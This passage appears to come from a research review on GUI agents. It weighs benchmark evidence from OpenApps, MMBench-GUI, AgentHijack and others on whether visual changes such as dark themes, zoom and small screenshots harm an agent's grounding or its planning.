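In an exploratory comparison by Wu and colleagues, agents that picked elements lost more performance under visual disturbances than the others did, so supplying locations may not always make agents more robust. Their action difference rate shows that an agent took a different route, but not whether grounding or planning caused the change.

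### Replacing one half of the agent

When an agent uses separate models for planning and grounding, researchers can replace one without changing the other. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) kept the planner fixed while improving the grounding model, then did the reverse. A stronger planner added only 3.58 points to the success rate, while a dedicated grounding model added far more, so *MMBench-GUI* concludes that grounding is the main bottleneck. *Agent S2* suggests that planning is, but its agent already had specialised grounding models, so there was less to gain from improving grounding further.

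Tran and colleagues tried a separate grounding model, UI-Venus-72B, in both familiar and new apps. The table averages their two groups of tasks with equal weight.

| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.5% | 44.8% | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 68.3% | 49.6% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.1% | 55.5% | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 77.9% | 57.9% | 20.1 |

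For GPT-5.1, the grounding model raised scores by about 5 points in both kinds of app, so the drop stayed the same. For Gemini, the drop shrank from 29.0 to 12.8 points in one group of tasks but grew from 20.1 to 27.3 in the other, so the smaller average drop is weak evidence that the grounding model helps.

New apps may mainly damage planning, but grounding could also explain the drop, because UI-Venus-72B has to find its targets in the new apps too. If they harm its clicks as much as they harm GPT-5.1's, the drop would stay the same even if grounding caused it. Only using the correct locations, instead of another model's predictions, would rule out grounding as the cause.

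To help with planning, Tran and colleagues also gave the agents a short list of sub-goals, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the instruction without seeing the app. The lists raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five, and they did not close the gap between original and new apps. Lacking an outline of the task therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' problem. They may still have planned badly within the app, because a sub-goal like "create the alarm" doesn't specify which menu to open.

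### Showing the changed screen to one model only

The most direct test would split the appearance change between the two models.

| Planner sees | Grounding model sees | What a drop would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Light theme | Light theme | (baseline) |
| Dark theme | Light theme | The dark theme harms planning |
| Light theme | Dark theme | The dark theme harms grounding |
| Dark theme | Dark theme | The total effect, including errors that one model could have corrected for the other |

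No such experiment appears to have been published. OpenApps would suit it well because each app stores its colours separately from its contents, so a program could render the same state in both themes at every step.

The planner would have to name its target in words that fit both versions, such as "the Save button" rather than "the blue button". The method also works best for changes that leave every element in place. If the window has reflowed, a planner working from the original might choose a link that has since moved into a menu, where the grounding model can't see it.

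### What UI-TARS did in the dark theme

Without a test that separates grounding from planning, the best clues to why UI-TARS collapsed in OpenApps come from its behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues counted loops (runs of repeated actions), invalid actions, and how often the agent opened an app unrelated to the task.

| Theme | Success rate | Loops per run | Invalid actions per run | Opened an irrelevant app |
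|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 41% | 1.2 | 2.12 | 5% |
| Dark | 5% | 2.2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Black and white | 42% | 0.9 | 1.88 | 5% |
| Script font | 43% | 1.2 | 1.91 | 2% |

Failed runs contain more loops than successful ones whatever the theme, averaging 1.5 across all agents compared with 0.20. At those rates, a fall in success from 41% to 5% would by itself raise the average from about 0.97 to 1.44 loops, roughly half of the increase UI-TARS showed. The rest of the increase suggests that UI-TARS also got stuck more often within failed runs in the dark theme, which is consistent with its clicks having no effect.

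The drop in invalid actions may be a side effect of how OpenApps counts them. One of UI-TARS's most common invalid actions was "finished()", its command for declaring a task complete, which the test program didn't recognise. An agent that seldom gets to the end of a task will seldom give that command. If this explains the drop, UI-TARS did not fail in the dark theme by stopping too early.

Ullrich and colleagues call opening an irrelevant app "intent misunderstanding". But the request was the same in every theme, and UI-TARS rarely made this error in the other three. It could have misread the app names, or chosen the link to the map but clicked the one to the shop. Comparing its written thoughts with its clicks would distinguish these errors.

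Opening a named page takes little planning, and UI-TARS always managed it in the default theme. In a smaller test that included this task, UI-TARS failed every run in the dark theme. These failures are therefore more likely to come from trouble seeing or clicking the target than from trouble with long plans, but the smaller test had only about nine runs per theme.

The other five agents, all of which had the accessibility tree, showed no comparable change in behaviour. GPT-4o averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 loops per run in each of the four themes, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4 opened an irrelevant app in any of them.

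### AgentHijack's training and its onlooker

*AgentHijack* proposes an agent that combines UI-TARS-1.5-7B, further trained by reinforcement learning on disturbed screens, with an "onlooker", a second model that describes what each action changed and checks for problems such as a locked screen. The training is meant to improve grounding. *AgentHijack* reports that removing either the training or the onlooker lowered success under several kinds of disturbance.

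With half-size screenshots, the two parts together raised the success rate by only 0.84 points, from 11.69% to 12.53%. That is about three tasks out of 369, well within the variation between runs. Neither part helped much, unless one did harm that the other made up for. On the locked screen, the full agent gained 9.67 points. The onlooker's instructions are to look for a login screen or a lost connection, and they don't mention image size.

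Better grounding could still help with small screenshots. The training rewarded completed tasks rather than accurate clicks, so it may have improved planning as much as grounding. And if the test program failed to convert coordinates from the smaller image, clicks would miss even with perfect grounding. The 128 training tasks also came from the benchmark, so some of the gains elsewhere may be due to familiarity with it.

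*AgentHijack* claims that visual disturbances damage grounding and supports this with selected runs. In one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicks beside its target on a half-size screenshot. In others, it does the same with red stars or a subtitle on the screen. But the stars lowered the model's success rate by less than 1 point and the subtitle by about 1.5, so the misplaced clicks evidently caused few tasks to fail, or would often have happened anyway.

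### Small specialised models and large general ones

The direct evidence that these changes damage grounding comes from models of about 7 billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B missed more named targets when the screen was zoomed out, and in the ScreenHaystack tests both missed far more when the target moved to an area of the screen where they were less accurate. Tests of whether the same changes also harm these models' planning are lacking, because the existing tests use single clicks, which require no planning.

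Large general models used to show the opposite pattern: they planned well but located targets poorly. In *GUI-360°* (2025), a benchmark built from desktop applications, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 hit 20% to 30% of targets, while the specialised 7-billion-parameter models UGround and GUI-Actor hit more than 50%. Because the general models missed most targets on ordinary screens, a missed click after an appearance change would be weak evidence that the change caused it.

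That profile is out of date for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra hits nearly all of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro on its own. When such a model fails in a changed interface, poor aim is a less obvious explanation than it was for GPT-4o, but ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test aim on altered screens. Wang and colleagues' pages would allow a quick check. If GPT-6 Astra hits as many named targets at 70% zoom as at 100% but completes fewer tasks on the zoomed pages, the cause must be a failure in planning or in reading the state of the screen.
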